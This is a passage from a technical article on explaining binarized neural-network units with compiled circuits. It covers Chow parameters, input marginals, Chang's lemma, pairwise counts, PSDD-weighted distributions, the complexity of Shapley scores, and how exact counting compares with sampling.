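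| Models (pixels that are on) | a and b; c and d | a and c; b and d |
| Firing rate | 2/16 | 2/16 |
| Marginals of a, b, c, d | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |

A small network can compute either one. To detect horizontal lines, one first-layer unit fires when a + b − c − d is at least 2, another fires when c + d − a − b is at least 2, and a second-layer unit fires when either of them does. Swapping b and c makes the network detect vertical lines instead. Both detectors have the same marginals as a unit that ignores all four pixels.

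Such collisions must be common among Boolean functions in general. There are 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, Boolean functions of a 3 × 3 patch. The model count can take 513 values, and the number of models containing each pixel can take at most 257, so there are fewer than 10²⁵ combinations. On average, more than 10¹²⁹ functions have the same Chow parameters. A given network can compute only a tiny fraction of these functions. In Shi and colleagues' digit classifier, for example, every second-layer unit depends on just 15 adjustable numbers. Someone who knows the network's layout can rule out most of the alternatives, but Chow's theorem doesn't guarantee that only one remains.

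### What a marginal measures

A short calculation shows what information a marginal contains and what it leaves out. Let p be the unit's firing rate and m the marginal of input i. The unit has p × 2ⁿ models, and i is on in a share m of them. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ inputs with i on, so the unit fires on a share 2pm of these. By the same reasoning, it fires on a share 2p(1 − m) of the inputs with i off. Subtracting gives

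(firing rate with i on) − (firing rate with i off) = 2p(2m − 1).

In the example unit, p is 1/2 and the marginal of A is 3/4, so the difference is 1/2. This matches the unit's behavior, since it fires on three of the four inputs with A on and one of the four with A off. Most papers on Chow parameters write inputs and outputs as −1 and +1, and define the parameter of an input as the average product of that input and the output, which equals this difference.

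The influence of an input is the share of settings of the other inputs for which flipping it changes the output. Turning the input on may switch the unit on in some of these settings and off in others. The influence adds the two shares, whereas the marginal reflects only the first minus the second. If the function is unate in the input, one share is 0, so the difference equals the influence, with a plus or minus sign for its direction. This holds for every input of a threshold function, as O'Donnell and Servedio point out.

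For other functions, the two shares can cancel. In the row unit, turning pixel a on switches the unit on when b is on and c and d are off, and switches it off when b is off and c and d are on. These are two of the eight settings of the other pixels, so a has an influence of 1/4. Their effects cancel, so the marginal stays at 1/2.

The missing influence is in the Fourier coefficients of groups of inputs. If inputs and output take the values −1 and +1, a group's coefficient is the average product of the output and all inputs in the group. *Improved bounds on Fourier entropy and Min-entropy* (2018) gives a standard formula in which an input's influence is the sum of the squared coefficients of all groups that contain it. The marginals depend only on the firing rate and the coefficients of single inputs. For the row unit, pixel a alone has a coefficient of 0, while its pairs with b, c and d and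 the group of all four pixels each have a coefficient of 1/4 or −1/4. The squares add up to 4 × 1/16 = 1/4, the influence of a. The column unit's coefficients have the same sizes and differ only in sign, for four of the six pairs.

The factor p in the identity also makes it misleading to compare marginals between units, because equally influential inputs can have very different marginals. Suppose two units each have ten inputs, and one fires only when all of them are on, while the other fires when at least one is on. Each input has an influence of 1/512 in both units, since it changes the output for only one of the 512 settings of the other nine. The first unit fires on one of the 1,024 possible settings, and every marginal is 1. The second fires on all but one, and every marginal is about 0.5005, barely above the 0.5 of an input with no influence. For a unit that fires nearly all the time,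 marginals computed over the settings where it stays off are more informative. For the second unit, these are all 0.

### Why marginals over many pixels are so faint

If a unit has many inputs, its marginals can't all be far from 1/2 unless it rarely fires. Each marginal that differs from 1/2 limits how many models the unit can have, and those models must make up a share p of all inputs.

Entropy makes this precise. It measures the uncertainty of a random choice in bits, with one bit for a fair coin toss. Choosing one of the unit's p × 2ⁿ models at random has an entropy of n − log₂(1/p). This can't exceed the sum of the entropies of the individual inputs. An input with marginal m has an entropy of at most

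1 − (2m − 1)² / (2 ln 2)

bits, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding this up over all inputs and rearranging gives

sum of (2m − 1)² over all inputs ≤ 2 ln(1/p).

This bound is called Chang's lemma. Impagliazzo, Moore and Russell (2012) prove it in *An Entropic Proof of Chang's Inequality* with the same comparison of entropies, and they report that the constant is the best possible.

For a unit that fires on half of all images, the limit is 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. With 256 pixels, the root-mean-square distance between the marginals and 1/2 is then at most 0.037. The Fourier coefficients give a slightly stricter limit in this case because their squares always add up to 1, which lowers the limit to 1 and the maximum distance to 0.031.

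One unit that comes close to this limit gives all 256 pixels equal weight and fires when at least about half are on. Each of its marginals is about 0.525. The unit depends on every pixel and follows a simple rule, but a grid of its marginals would look almost blank unless the colours were rescaled. If the same rule is applied to a 3 × 3 patch, so that the unit fires when at least five of the nine pixels are on, the marginals are 0.64.

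The limit applies to all inputs together, so a few marginals can still be extreme. If a unit copies one pixel, that pixel has a marginal of 1 and the other 255 stay at 1/2. But a unit whose 256 marginals typically lie 1/4 away from 1/2 can fire on at most about one image in 10¹⁴. The faint pattern in Shi and colleagues' marginal grid therefore does not show that the pixels matter little, because such a pattern would be hard to avoid in any unit that uses many pixels and fires often.

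### Counting pairs of inputs

The circuit that gives the marginals can also give pairwise marginals, the share of a unit's models in which two particular inputs are both on. These separate the examples that single marginals confuse. XOR never has both inputs on when it fires, while XNOR does in half of its models. The row and column units differ in the same way:

| Both pixels on | Unit for rows | Unit for columns |
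|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1/2 | 0 |
| c and d | 1/2 | 0 |
| a and c | 0 | 1/2 |
| b and d | 0 | 1/2 |
| a and d | 0 | 0 |
| b and c | 0 | 0 |

Pixels a and b form the top row, and the table shows that they are on together in the row unit but never in the column unit. A reader could tell from these numbers alone which unit detects rows.

Chow's theorem extends to pairs of inputs. A quadratic threshold function fires when a weighted sum of inputs and products of two inputs reaches a threshold. XOR is an example, since it fires when x + y − 2xy is at least 1. No other Boolean function has the same model count, marginals and pairwise marginals as a given quadratic threshold function. Diakonikolas and Kane (2018), in *Degree-d Chow Parameters Robustly Determine Degree-d PTFs (and Algorithmic Applications)*, credit this result to Bruck (1990). The proof is the same as Chow's, except that s(x) now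 also contains products, whose sums over the function's models are given by the pairwise counts.

The row unit is a quadratic threshold function too. It fires when

ab + cd − ac − ad − bc − bd ≥ 1,

so its pairwise marginals distinguish it from all 65,535 other functions of four pixels. Another example comes from the kind of classifier that Chan and Darwiche first compiled. A tree-augmented naive Bayes classifier is a naive Bayes classifier in which each attribute may also depend on one other attribute. Chubarian and Turán, in *Interpretability of Bayesian Network Classifiers*, show that with yes-or-no attributes it is a quadratic threshold function, so pairwise marginals are enough to identify it.

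Small errors are a bigger worry here than with single units. Diakonikolas and Kane proved that nearly correct pairwise marginals identify nearly the right quadratic threshold function, however many inputs it has. But their proof requires such extreme precision that it offers no practical guarantee. They believe far less precision would be enough.

Pairwise marginals don't determine what every unit computes. Odd parity and even parity of three inputs both have four models, marginals of 1/2 and pairwise marginals of 1/4. Telling them apart requires counting the models in which all three inputs are on, and odd parity has one while even parity has none. Parity of more inputs requires counts over larger groups of inputs.

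The numbers also become hard to read. An image of 256 pixels has 32,640 pairs and almost 2.8 million groups of three. The pattern across pairs can be even fainter than across single pixels. *Fourier level inequalities on the discrete cube* (2026) states a version of Chang's lemma for larger groups. For a unit that fires on one image in 1,000, it implies that the probability that two pixels have the same colour differs from 1/2 by a root-mean-square average of at most about 0.05 over all pairs, compared with 0.12 for single marginals. An interpreter who doesn't already suspect a particular pair could easily miss the pattern.

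### Comparing a unit with a formula

With a specific hypothesis about what a unit detects, one can test it directly. Let f be the unit's function and c a formula that expresses the hypothesis, such as "one row is lit and the other is dark". A natural measure of their overlap is

(number of models of "f and c") / (number of models of "f or c").

The overlap is 1 if f and c are the same function, and 0 if no input satisfies both. A program can calculate it exactly by compiling c into an SDD on the same vtree as f, joining the two with "and", and counting the models of the result. The denominator doesn't need another circuit, since it equals the model count of f plus that of c, minus that of "f and c".

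For the row unit, five hypotheses give the following results:

| Hypothesis c | Models of c | "f and c" | "f or c" | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One row is lit and the other is dark | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| The two pixels in each row match | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1/2 |
| Exactly two pixels are lit | 6 | 2 | 6 | 1/3 |
| The top row is lit | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1/5 |
| One column is lit and the other is dark | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

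The row and column units have the same marginals but an overlap of 0, so the test detects a difference that does not appear in the marginals.

Interpreting an overlap between 0 and 1 requires a baseline. Two statistically independent functions that are each true on half of all inputs have an overlap of 1/3, because both are true on a quarter of the inputs and at least one is true on three quarters. Comparing XOR with the hypothesis "x is on" also gives 1/3, so knowing x alone does not help predict whether XOR fires. For independent functions with firing rates p and q, the baseline is pq / (p + q − pq).

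When the overlap is below 1, the circuit can also show what is wrong with the hypothesis. The models of "f and not c" are inputs on which the unit fires although the formula doesn't predict it, and those of "c and not f" are inputs on which the formula wrongly predicts firing. For the hypothesis "the two pixels in each row match", the only errors are the all-dark and all-lit patches, on which the formula wrongly predicts firing. Adding the condition that exactly one row is lit corrects the hypothesis. If "c and not f" has no models, c guarantees that the unit fires, as a prime implicant does.

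A marginal is a comparison of this kind. If c is the formula "input i is on", the number of models of "f and c" divided by the number of models of f is the marginal of i. If c is "inputs i and j are on", the same ratio is their pairwise marginal. Computing the marginals tests only the simplest hypotheses, but it tests all of them at once, so nobody has to think of the right one beforehand.

Overlap is a poor measure for very specific hypotheses. Suppose c requires 40 particular pixels of a 256-pixel image to match a drawn stroke, and the unit fires on every image that satisfies c. If the unit also fires on half of all images, the overlap is only 2⁻³⁹, or about two in a trillion, because nearly all the images on which it fires do not contain the stroke. Dividing the number of models of "f and c" by the number of models of c is more useful here. The result is 1 because the stroke always makes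 the unit fire, and comparing it with the firing rate of 1/2 shows how much difference the stroke makes.

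## Over which inputs should one count?

A plain model count gives all 2ⁿ inputs equal weight, and for a unit that reads a whole image, nearly all of those inputs look like noise. If each of 256 pixels is independently black or white with equal probability, about 128 will be white, rarely more than 25 above or below that, and they will be scattered without pattern. A vertical stroke three pixels wide and 13 pixels long has only 39 white pixels, and about one image in 10³⁰ has 40 or fewer. Real digits therefore have practically no effect on a unit's marginals, unless the unit fires almost only on sparse images.

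The problem is milder for a filter that covers a small patch. A 3 × 3 patch has only 512 settings, and handwriting produces many of them. But the plain count still gives a checkerboard the same weight as an all-black patch, even though most patches in an image of a thin white stroke are all black.

### What equal weights can and cannot show

Weighting all inputs equally requires no dataset, and anyone who compiles the same unit gets the same marginals. It also covers inputs that a dataset would miss, such as images from a new scanner or ones that an attacker has constructed. However, marginals are averages, so they hardly change if the unit responds strangely to one image out of 10⁷⁷, and that response can go undetected.

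Guarantees are better for finding such cases, and they don't depend on how likely each input is. In Shi and colleagues' classifier, three white pixels force the answer "0" whatever the other pixels are, and a unate pixel remains unate under any input distribution. The choice of inputs matters for averages such as the firing rate and the marginals.

Shi and colleagues trained two networks to tell 1 from 2, and the networks' average robustness depends heavily on which images are counted. Over all possible images, reversing an answer takes 11.77 pixel flips on average for the first network and 3.62 for the second. Over the test images, the averages are 4.47 and 2.61. The first network is more robust by both measures, but its lead shrinks from a factor of more than three to a factor of 1.7. Using the average over all possible images to predict how the first network handles real digits would overestimate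 its robustness by a factor of 2.6.

### Two changes to the example

The three-input unit fires when at least two of these conditions hold: A is on, B is on, C is off. Suppose A and B are neighbouring pixels that always have the same colour. Only four inputs are then possible, and the unit fires on the two with A and B on. C no longer affects the output, because the first two conditions always hold or fail together.

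Now suppose instead that the inputs are independent, A and B are on half the time, and C is on 90 per cent of the time. With C on, the unit needs both A and B, which has probability 1/4. With C off, it needs at least one of them, which has probability 3/4. It therefore fires with probability

0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.30.

C is on in 0.225 of this 0.30, so its marginal is 0.75. The table gives each input's marginal, with its prior (its probability before conditioning on firing) in brackets.

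| Distribution | Unit fires | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight inputs equally likely | 0.50 | 0.75 (0.50) | 0.75 (0.50) | 0.25 (0.50) |
| A always equals B | 0.50 | 1 (0.50) | 1 (0.50) | 0.50 (0.50) |
| C on 90 per cent of the time | 0.30 | 0.92 (0.50) | 0.92 (0.50) | 0.75 (0.90) |

In the last row, the right comparison for C's marginal is its prior, 0.90. Comparing it with 1/2 would suggest that C helps the unit fire, when C can only prevent it. By Bayes' rule, an input's marginal divided by its prior equals the unit's firing rate with that input on divided by the unit's overall firing rate. For C this ratio is 0.25/0.30, or about 0.83, so the unit fires less often than average when C is on.

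Comparing a marginal with the prior is reliable only if the inputs are independent. Suppose all three inputs always have the same value. The unit then fires exactly when all of them are on, so C has a marginal of 1 against a prior of 1/2, even though its weight is negative. Under a realistic distribution, then, a high marginal shows that an input tends to be on when the unit fires, but not that it helps the unit fire.

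Realistic distributions also weaken Chow's theorem. His proof still works if each input's term is multiplied by its probability, but it then shows only that two functions with the same firing probability and marginals agree on every input that can occur. When A always equals B, the example unit has the same firing probability and marginals as a unit that copies A. The two units agree on every input that can occur, but they respond differently when A is on, B is off and C is on.

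### Weights, constraints and learned distributions

Literal weights are enough if the inputs are independent. A program could set each pixel's weight to the share of training images where it is white, then run the usual two passes. Each pixel in the resulting images would have the right average brightness, but the images would still be speckled because neighbouring pixels would vary independently.

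Weights can also concentrate the count around one image. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2021), like Izza and colleagues, look for inputs that are likely to settle a decision when the rest are set by coin tosses. They contrast this with Anchors, an explanation method that addresses a similar question but draws examples from the neighbourhood of the one being explained. For a compiled unit, changing the weights is enough to count over one version of such a neighbourhood. If we start with A and B on and C off, and each input flips independently with probability 0.1, then each of the unit's three conditions holds with probability 0.9, and the unit keeps firing with probability 0.972.

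If some combinations of inputs are impossible, a program can compile a constraint that excludes them and join it to the unit's circuit with "and". For the rule "A equals B", the constraint has four models and the joint circuit has two, which gives the second row of the table. Constraints are most useful where the encoding imposes them. For example, if ten binary inputs represent one attribute with ten possible values, exactly one input is on, so only ten of the 1,024 combinations are valid. But a constraint can only rule combinations out, so it can require neighbouring pixels to match but can't express that they usually do.

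A probabilistic sentential decision diagram (PSDD), which is an SDD with a probability on each input of each or-gate, can express such tendencies. An and-gate multiplies the probabilities of its two parts, and an or-gate takes a weighted average over its inputs. Given the structure, a program can learn the probabilities on the or-gate inputs from data by counting how often each prime is true among the examples that reach its gate.

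Suppose that in 1,000 patches, A and B are both on in 450, both off in 450 and different in 100, split evenly. C is on half the time in each group. On the vtree with A and B on the left and C on the right, the calculation is:

| Prime | Probability | The unit fires | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.45 | always | 0.45 |
| exactly one of A, B | 0.10 | when C is off | 0.05 |
| neither A nor B | 0.45 | never | 0 |

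The unit fires with probability 0.50, and the marginals are 0.95 for A and B and 0.45 for C. These marginals lie between their values when the inputs are independent coin tosses and their values when A and B always match. A PSDD could also give C a different probability in each row.

For larger diagrams, a program works through the PSDD and the unit's SDD together, pairing gates that belong to the same vtree node. For two or-gates, it adds the results for all pairs of their inputs, weighted by the PSDD's probabilities. For two and-gates, it multiplies the result for the two left parts by the result for the two right parts. This multiplication is correct because both gates split the variables in the same way, which is why the diagrams must share a vtree. *Restructuring Tractable Probabilistic Circuits* (2024) describes this kind of multiplication as the main advantage of circuits that follow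 a vtree. The running time grows with the product of the two diagrams' sizes. Multiplying the diagrams produces another circuit, so two more passes over it give all the marginals.

Khosravi, Choi and colleagues (2019), in *On Tractable Computation of Expected Predictions*, tested such pairs of circuits on real data. For handwritten digits, they took an existing classifier with 99.4 per cent accuracy and learned a PSDD on its vtree. They hid some of the pixels and averaged the classifier's output over the possible values of those pixels, weighted by their probability under the PSDD. They could only approximate this average because the classifier ends in a sigmoid, but the approximation gave more accurate predictions than replacing the hidden pixels with typical values.

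Another of their examples shows why one might want a learned distribution instead of the data themselves. They compared the insurance costs that a model predicted for female smokers with one child in two regions of the United States. The data included only four such women in one region and three in the other. The PSDD still gave averages, 30,974 and 27,250, because it was also fitted to everyone else's data. The same difficulty arises with a unit that rarely fires, since few examples are available to estimate its marginals. But the fewer examples there are, the more the answer depends on the PSDD's assumptions. The calculation is exact for the PSDD's distribution, but that distribution is only an estimate of the real one.

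### Which combinations stay tractable?

If the PSDD and the unit's circuit follow different vtrees, their gates no longer match up. Khosravi and colleagues proved that the calculation is then #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the models of an arbitrary formula. Their proof concerns regression circuits, which resemble SDDs but output a number. With a shared vtree, they can compute the average and variance of such a circuit's output in polynomial time. Applying a sigmoid to the output makes even the average NP-hard to compute. A compiled step unit avoids this difficulty because its SDD already includes the step, but compiling it may have taken a lot of computation for the same reason.

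Researchers have studied the choice of distribution most closely for Shapley scores, which Bertossi and León computed from expected outputs with some inputs fixed. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proved that with independent inputs, these scores are exactly as hard to compute as the expected output. The expected output is easy to get from the scores, because they add up to the actual output minus the expected one.

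The other direction uses a polynomial. Take the example unit with all three inputs on, and fair coin tosses for any input whose value is not yet known. With nothing fixed, the unit fires with probability 1/2. Fixing one input gives 3/4, 3/4 or 1/4, which add up to 7/4. Fixing two gives 1, 1/2 or 1/2, which add up to 2, and fixing all three gives 1. These sums are the coefficients in

(1 + z)³ × E(z) = 1/2 + (7/4)z + 2z² + z³,

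where E(z) is the probability that the unit fires when each input is on with probability (1/2 + z)/(1 + z). For z = 1, this probability is 3/4, the unit fires with probability 0.65625, and both sides equal 5.25. Four different values of z give four equations, which are enough to find the four coefficients without listing any subsets. Doing the same with one input held on and then held off yields that input's Shapley score. On a compiled circuit, each value of z requires one weighted count.

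When inputs depend on each other, researchers have to decide what "expected output" means. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, compare three versions. Conditional scores draw the unknown inputs from their distribution given the known ones. Interventional scores draw them without regard to the known ones. Baseline scores set them to fixed reference values. For the example unit with all three inputs on, the scores are:

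| Treatment of unknown inputs | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin tosses | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1/6 |
| Independent, C on 90 per cent of the time | 11/30 | 11/30 | −1/30 |
| A always equals B, conditional | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| A always equals B, interventional | 7/24 | 7/24 | −1/12 |
| Baseline with all inputs off | 2/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 |

The interventional score for C isn't 0 because the calculation includes inputs on which A and B differ, even though they never do in this distribution. Conditional scores avoid impossible inputs, but they are harder to compute. For decision trees, Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues report the following results, which also include hidden Markov models, distributions in which an unobserved state changes from one input to the next:

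| Version | Independent inputs | The dataset itself | Hidden Markov model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | polynomial | NP-hard | #P-hard |
| Interventional | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Baseline | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |

In the middle column, computing a unit's marginals on a dataset only requires running the unit on every example. Conditional Shapley scores are harder because they require an average for every subset of the inputs, and each subset selects different examples. Van den Broeck and colleagues found that these scores are intractable even for trivial classifiers when the inputs follow a naive Bayes distribution, so the distribution can make the problem hard even when the function is simple.

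A simple input distribution doesn't make a difficult function tractable either. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) lists computing Shapley scores with independent inputs as #P-complete for a single linear classifier, such as a step unit, but polynomial for a single decision tree. Finding the smallest set of inputs that guarantees a decision is instead polynomial for the linear classifier and NP-complete for the tree. Guarantees are therefore easy to find from a unit's weights, but counting needs a different representation.

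For whole binarized networks, the difficulty of computing interventional scores depends more on width (the number of units per layer) than on depth (the number of layers). Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) prove in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* that the computation takes polynomial time if the width is bounded, but is hard even at constant depth if the width is unbounded. Their method converts the network into a tensor train, a chain of small arrays with one array for each input, and allows the distribution to be a tensor train too. As with the PSDD, the function and the distribution need compatible structures.

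### Patterns that no input can produce

For a unit in a later layer, one also has to choose which variables to count over. A uniform count over the unit's immediate inputs can include patterns that never occur, as in the XOR network.

The first layer of Shi and colleagues' classifier has a 3 × 3 filter that moves two pixels at a time, so horizontal neighbours share a column of pixels. Such a filter could detect an edge between dark on the left and light on the right by firing when the middle pixel of its right column is on and the middle pixel of its left column is off. Two horizontal neighbours could then never fire together, because the left one needs the middle pixel of the shared column to be on and the right one needs it to be off.

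Suppose a second-layer unit reads a 2 × 2 block of these detectors and fires when at least three of them do. At most one detector in each row can fire, so no more than two fire together and no image can make the unit fire. Yet counting over the unit's immediate inputs gives five models out of 16 and a marginal of 4/5 for every detector, which would suggest an active unit that responds to edges.

Less extreme units also change. If the second-layer unit fires when at least one detector does, the results depend on the count as follows:

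| Counted over | Unit fires | Prior of one detector | Marginal of one detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 patterns | 15/16 | 1/2 | 8/15 |
| The nine patterns that can occur | 8/9 | 1/3 | 3/8 |
| All images | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

The second row comes from joining the unit's circuit with the constraint that neighbouring detectors in the same row never fire together. This removes the impossible patterns but still gives the remaining ones equal weight, although half of all images leave both detectors in a given row off. The third row weights each pattern by the number of images that produce it. To compute it, a program compiles the unit and the detector as functions of the pixels, joins the two SDDs with "and", and divides the model count of the result by that of the unit alone. The marginals still refer to the detectors, which may be easier to interpret than pixels.

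The share of patterns that can occur may be tiny. In a network built with one hidden unit for each row of a truth table, exactly one hidden unit fires on any input. With three inputs, such a network has eight hidden units, and only eight of their 256 patterns are possible. Finding the possible patterns is hard in general, because deciding whether some input meets all the threshold conditions for a given pattern is NP-complete. If the hidden units already have SDDs over the network's inputs, a program can combine them for that pattern and check whether the result has a model, as long as the combined SDD stays small.

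Counting over all images still gives most of the weight to noise. To describe how a hidden unit behaves on real images, one could record the activations of the layer below on a dataset and learn a PSDD over them, using the vtree of the unit's circuit. The unit's circuit has only its immediate inputs as variables, so it can be much smaller than a circuit over pixels. The PSDD may give some probability to activation patterns that no image can produce, unless its structure includes a constraint that rules them out.

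## How far does exact counting scale, and when would sampling do?

Shi and colleagues compiled a small network for each of the 45 pairs of handwritten digits. They shrank MNIST images to 14 × 14 black-and-white pixels. Each network moves one 4 × 4 filter across the image in steps of four, which gives nine hidden units, and a single output unit reads those nine. Training therefore adjusts only 27 numbers. The compiler kept two digits of precision for the weights and ran on a laptop processor with 16 GB of memory. Six of the 45 results show the range:

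| Digits | Test accuracy | SDD nodes | SDD edges | Compilation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 8 | 90.72% | 819 | 1,923 | 1.74 s |
| 3 and 8 | 91.21% | 923 | 2,318 | 1.38 s |
| 0 and 1 | 99.51% | 1,897 | 5,410 | 3.52 s |
| 4 and 9 | 84.28% | 1,642 | 4,677 | 2.36 s |
| 6 and 7 | 96.09% | 1,642 | 4,607 | 47.43 s |
| 4 and 6 | 95.70% | 2,686 | 8,351 | 6.35 s |

The network for the pair 6 and 7 took the longest to compile, and 37 of the 45 networks took less than ten seconds. The size of the final SDD is a poor guide to compilation time. The SDD for 6 and 7 has the same number of nodes as the one for 4 and 9 but took 20 times as long to compile, probably because the compiler built much larger SDDs along the way.

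Choi and colleagues' earlier compiler handled only networks for 5 × 5 images. Shi and colleagues attribute the progress mainly to the running-sum table for whole-number weights. The layout must also have helped, because a filter with 16 inputs needs at most 757 OBDD nodes even with unrounded weights, and the nine patches share no pixels.

Because the patches do not overlap, a program can count the models of these networks without an SDD. It first lists the 65,536 settings of one patch to find the share q on which the filter fires. Under uniform inputs, the nine hidden units then fire independently, each with probability q. A setting of the hidden units with k of them on therefore has probability qᵏ(1 − q)⁹⁻ᵏ. The program checks all 512 such settings and adds up the probabilities of those on which the output unit fires.

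The pixel marginals follow from the same two tables. Let h be the probability that a pixel's hidden unit is on, given that the output unit fires. Let a be the pixel's marginal when the filter fires, and b its marginal when the filter stays off. The pixel's marginal for the output unit is then

a × h + b × (1 − h).

So 66,048 table rows are enough to compute every marginal exactly, although the image has 196 pixels. The experiment shows that the compiler works on a complete network, but the task was easier than the pixel count suggests.

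The USPS network for the digits 0 and 1, whose patches do overlap, has an SDD with 28,735 edges, more than three times as many as the largest SDD in the table. Bertossi and León's later network had 13 inputs.

### What makes the circuits grow

To see why overlap matters, suppose the root of the vtree separates the left part of an image from the rest. In the 14 × 14 network, the first column of patches affects the answer only through three hidden units. Fixing its pixels therefore leaves one of at most 2³ = 8 functions of the remaining pixels, so a compressed SDD needs at most eight primes at the root.

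In the 16 × 16 USPS network, neighbouring second-layer units share a column of pixels. If the left part consists of the first column of blocks, it affects the rest through three second-layer units and 13 shared pixels. These 16 binary values raise the limit on the circuit's size from 2³ = 8 to 2¹⁶ = 65,536. The actual circuit is smaller, but the limit grows exponentially with the number of shared pixels.

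Both limits assume a vtree that keeps each patch together. If the root put half of every 4 × 4 patch on each side, the left half of each patch could contribute up to 256 different running sums. Nine patches would then allow up to 256⁹ combinations, or about 5 × 10²¹. Shi and colleagues' compiler searched for a better vtree whenever it had more than 32,768 SDD nodes in use. It also started compiling each network with the final vtree from one it had already compiled, a sensible shortcut when the layout stays the same.

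Fully connected layers have the most overlap, since every unit reads every input. The compiler tracks one running sum for a single unit with whole-number weights, but k sums at once for k units that read the same pixels. If each sum can take 1,000 values, three units allow a billion combinations. Greater precision increases this number because each sum can then take more values.

Further layers don't raise this limit, since they depend only on the outputs of the k units. This fits Marzouk, Bassan and Katz's result that width matters more than depth in binarized networks. But depth does matter in a convolutional network, because units in higher layers depend on larger parts of the image, and these parts usually overlap.

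### Networks built from small truth tables

Another option is to design the network so that a program can list each filter's output for every possible input. In *Truth Table Net*, Benamira, Peyrin and colleagues limit every filter to 16 binary inputs, so its truth table has at most 65,536 rows. A standard computer can fill in the table in less than a millisecond.

*A Scalable, Interpretable, Verifiable & Differentiable Logic Gate Convolutional Neural Network Architecture* (Benamira, Guérand and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, gives a small example. A filter has four inputs with weights of 10, −1, 3 and −5, and fires when the weighted sum is positive. Its 16-row truth table simplifies to a rule: the first input is on, or the third is on and the fourth is off. The second input has no effect, despite its nonzero weight. The rule has ten models, and counting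 them gives marginals of 4/5, 1/2, 3/5 and 2/5 for the four inputs.

This example is a threshold function. Each filter in the finished design has two layers of real-valued weights with a nonlinear function between them, so it can also compute functions such as XOR that no single threshold unit can. Only its inputs and output are binary. Training uses gradient descent with an approximate gradient for the step functions.

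The restriction on inputs costs accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Benamira and colleagues report the following results:

| Network | Accuracy | Logic gates |
|---|---|---|
| Filters with 6 inputs | 50.10% | 565,000 |
| Filters with 12 inputs | 70.75% | 189 million |
| Filters with 12 inputs, after an ordinary first layer | 84.63% | 1.2 billion |
| A binarized network, for comparison | 91.00% | 87.4 billion |

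The ordinary first layer uses real-valued weights and reads the original image. It recovers much of the lost accuracy, but the truth tables then describe combinations of that layer's outputs instead of pixels. With such a layer and 16-input filters, the design reached 41.6 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The first binarized networks had reached 27.9 per cent, and newer ones reach about 70 to 75 per cent.

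A truth table gives a filter's exact marginals over its immediate inputs. It doesn't make exact counting feasible for the whole network, because the inputs to higher filters still depend on shared pixels. Benamira and colleagues used their tables to answer yes/no questions rather than for counting. A SAT solver took 0.06 seconds on average to determine whether small changes to an MNIST image could change the network's answer. The leading verifier for ordinary networks, α,β-CROWN, took 96 seconds on its own benchmark networks. Because the networks differ, the gap reflects the advantage of the network design more than that of the solver.

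Other researchers have also changed the network to suit the solver. *In Search for a SAT-Friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture* (Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) does this for binarized networks. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (Kresse, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that learn logic gates in place of multiplications.

### Do marginals need a compiled circuit?

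A marginal is an average, so a program can estimate it by sampling. The program feeds the network random inputs, keeps those on which the unit fires, and records how often each input variable is on among them. By Hoeffding's inequality, with N kept samples, the probability that the estimate of one marginal is off by t or more is at most 2e^(−2Nt²).

To cover 256 marginals at once, we can add up their 256 chances of error. Keeping the total below 5 per cent with t = 0.01 requires

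256 × 2e^(−2N × 0.01²) ≤ 0.05,

which gives N of about 46,000. If the unit fires on half of all inputs, this takes about 92,000 forward passes, meaning runs of the network on one input each. The cost depends heavily on the accuracy and on the firing rate p:

| Largest error | Firing samples | Passes if p = 1/2 | Passes if p = 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 46,000 | 92,000 | 46 million |
| 0.001 | 4.6 million | 9.2 million | 4.6 billion |
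| 0.0001 | 460 million | 920 million | 460 billion |

The number of inputs hardly affects how many firing samples are needed. Estimating one marginal to within 0.01 takes about 18,000, and estimating a million marginals together takes about 88,000.

For Shi and colleagues' MNIST networks, one pass takes 153 multiplications and additions. If the output unit fires half the time, sampling takes 92,000 passes, or about 14 million of these operations. A laptop can do that in a small fraction of a second, while the fastest compilation took 1.38 seconds. So sampling would have been quicker even on networks small enough to compile.

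Sampling also has fewer requirements. The weights don't need to be rounded, the units below can use sigmoids or ReLUs, and the inputs can come from a dataset or any other distribution a program can sample from. The same forward passes can be used for every unit. For a network of 1,000 units with 256 inputs each, about 81,000 samples on which each unit fires are enough to estimate all 256,000 marginals to within 0.01.

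An error of 0.01 may still be too large, because the 256 marginals of a unit that fires on half of all images are typically within about 0.03 of 1/2. Reducing the error to 0.001 takes 100 times as many passes, but for the MNIST networks that is only about 1.4 billion steps, or a few seconds.

No feasible sample would reveal much smaller deviations. For example, a unit that fires whenever at least one of 30 inputs is on has marginals about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ above 1/2. An exact count would reveal this difference, but such a small deviation is little help in understanding what the unit usually does. It is mainly useful for showing that the unit depends on that input, since otherwise the marginal would be exactly 1/2.

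Sampling can't prove a rule that holds without exception either. For example, Shi and colleagues' USPS classifier answers "0" whenever three particular pixels are white. If someone had tested 92,000 random images with those pixels white and found no exception, they could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about one in 31,000 such images are exceptions. More than 10⁷¹ exceptions could still exist, whereas the SDD shows that there are none.

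### When a unit hardly ever fires

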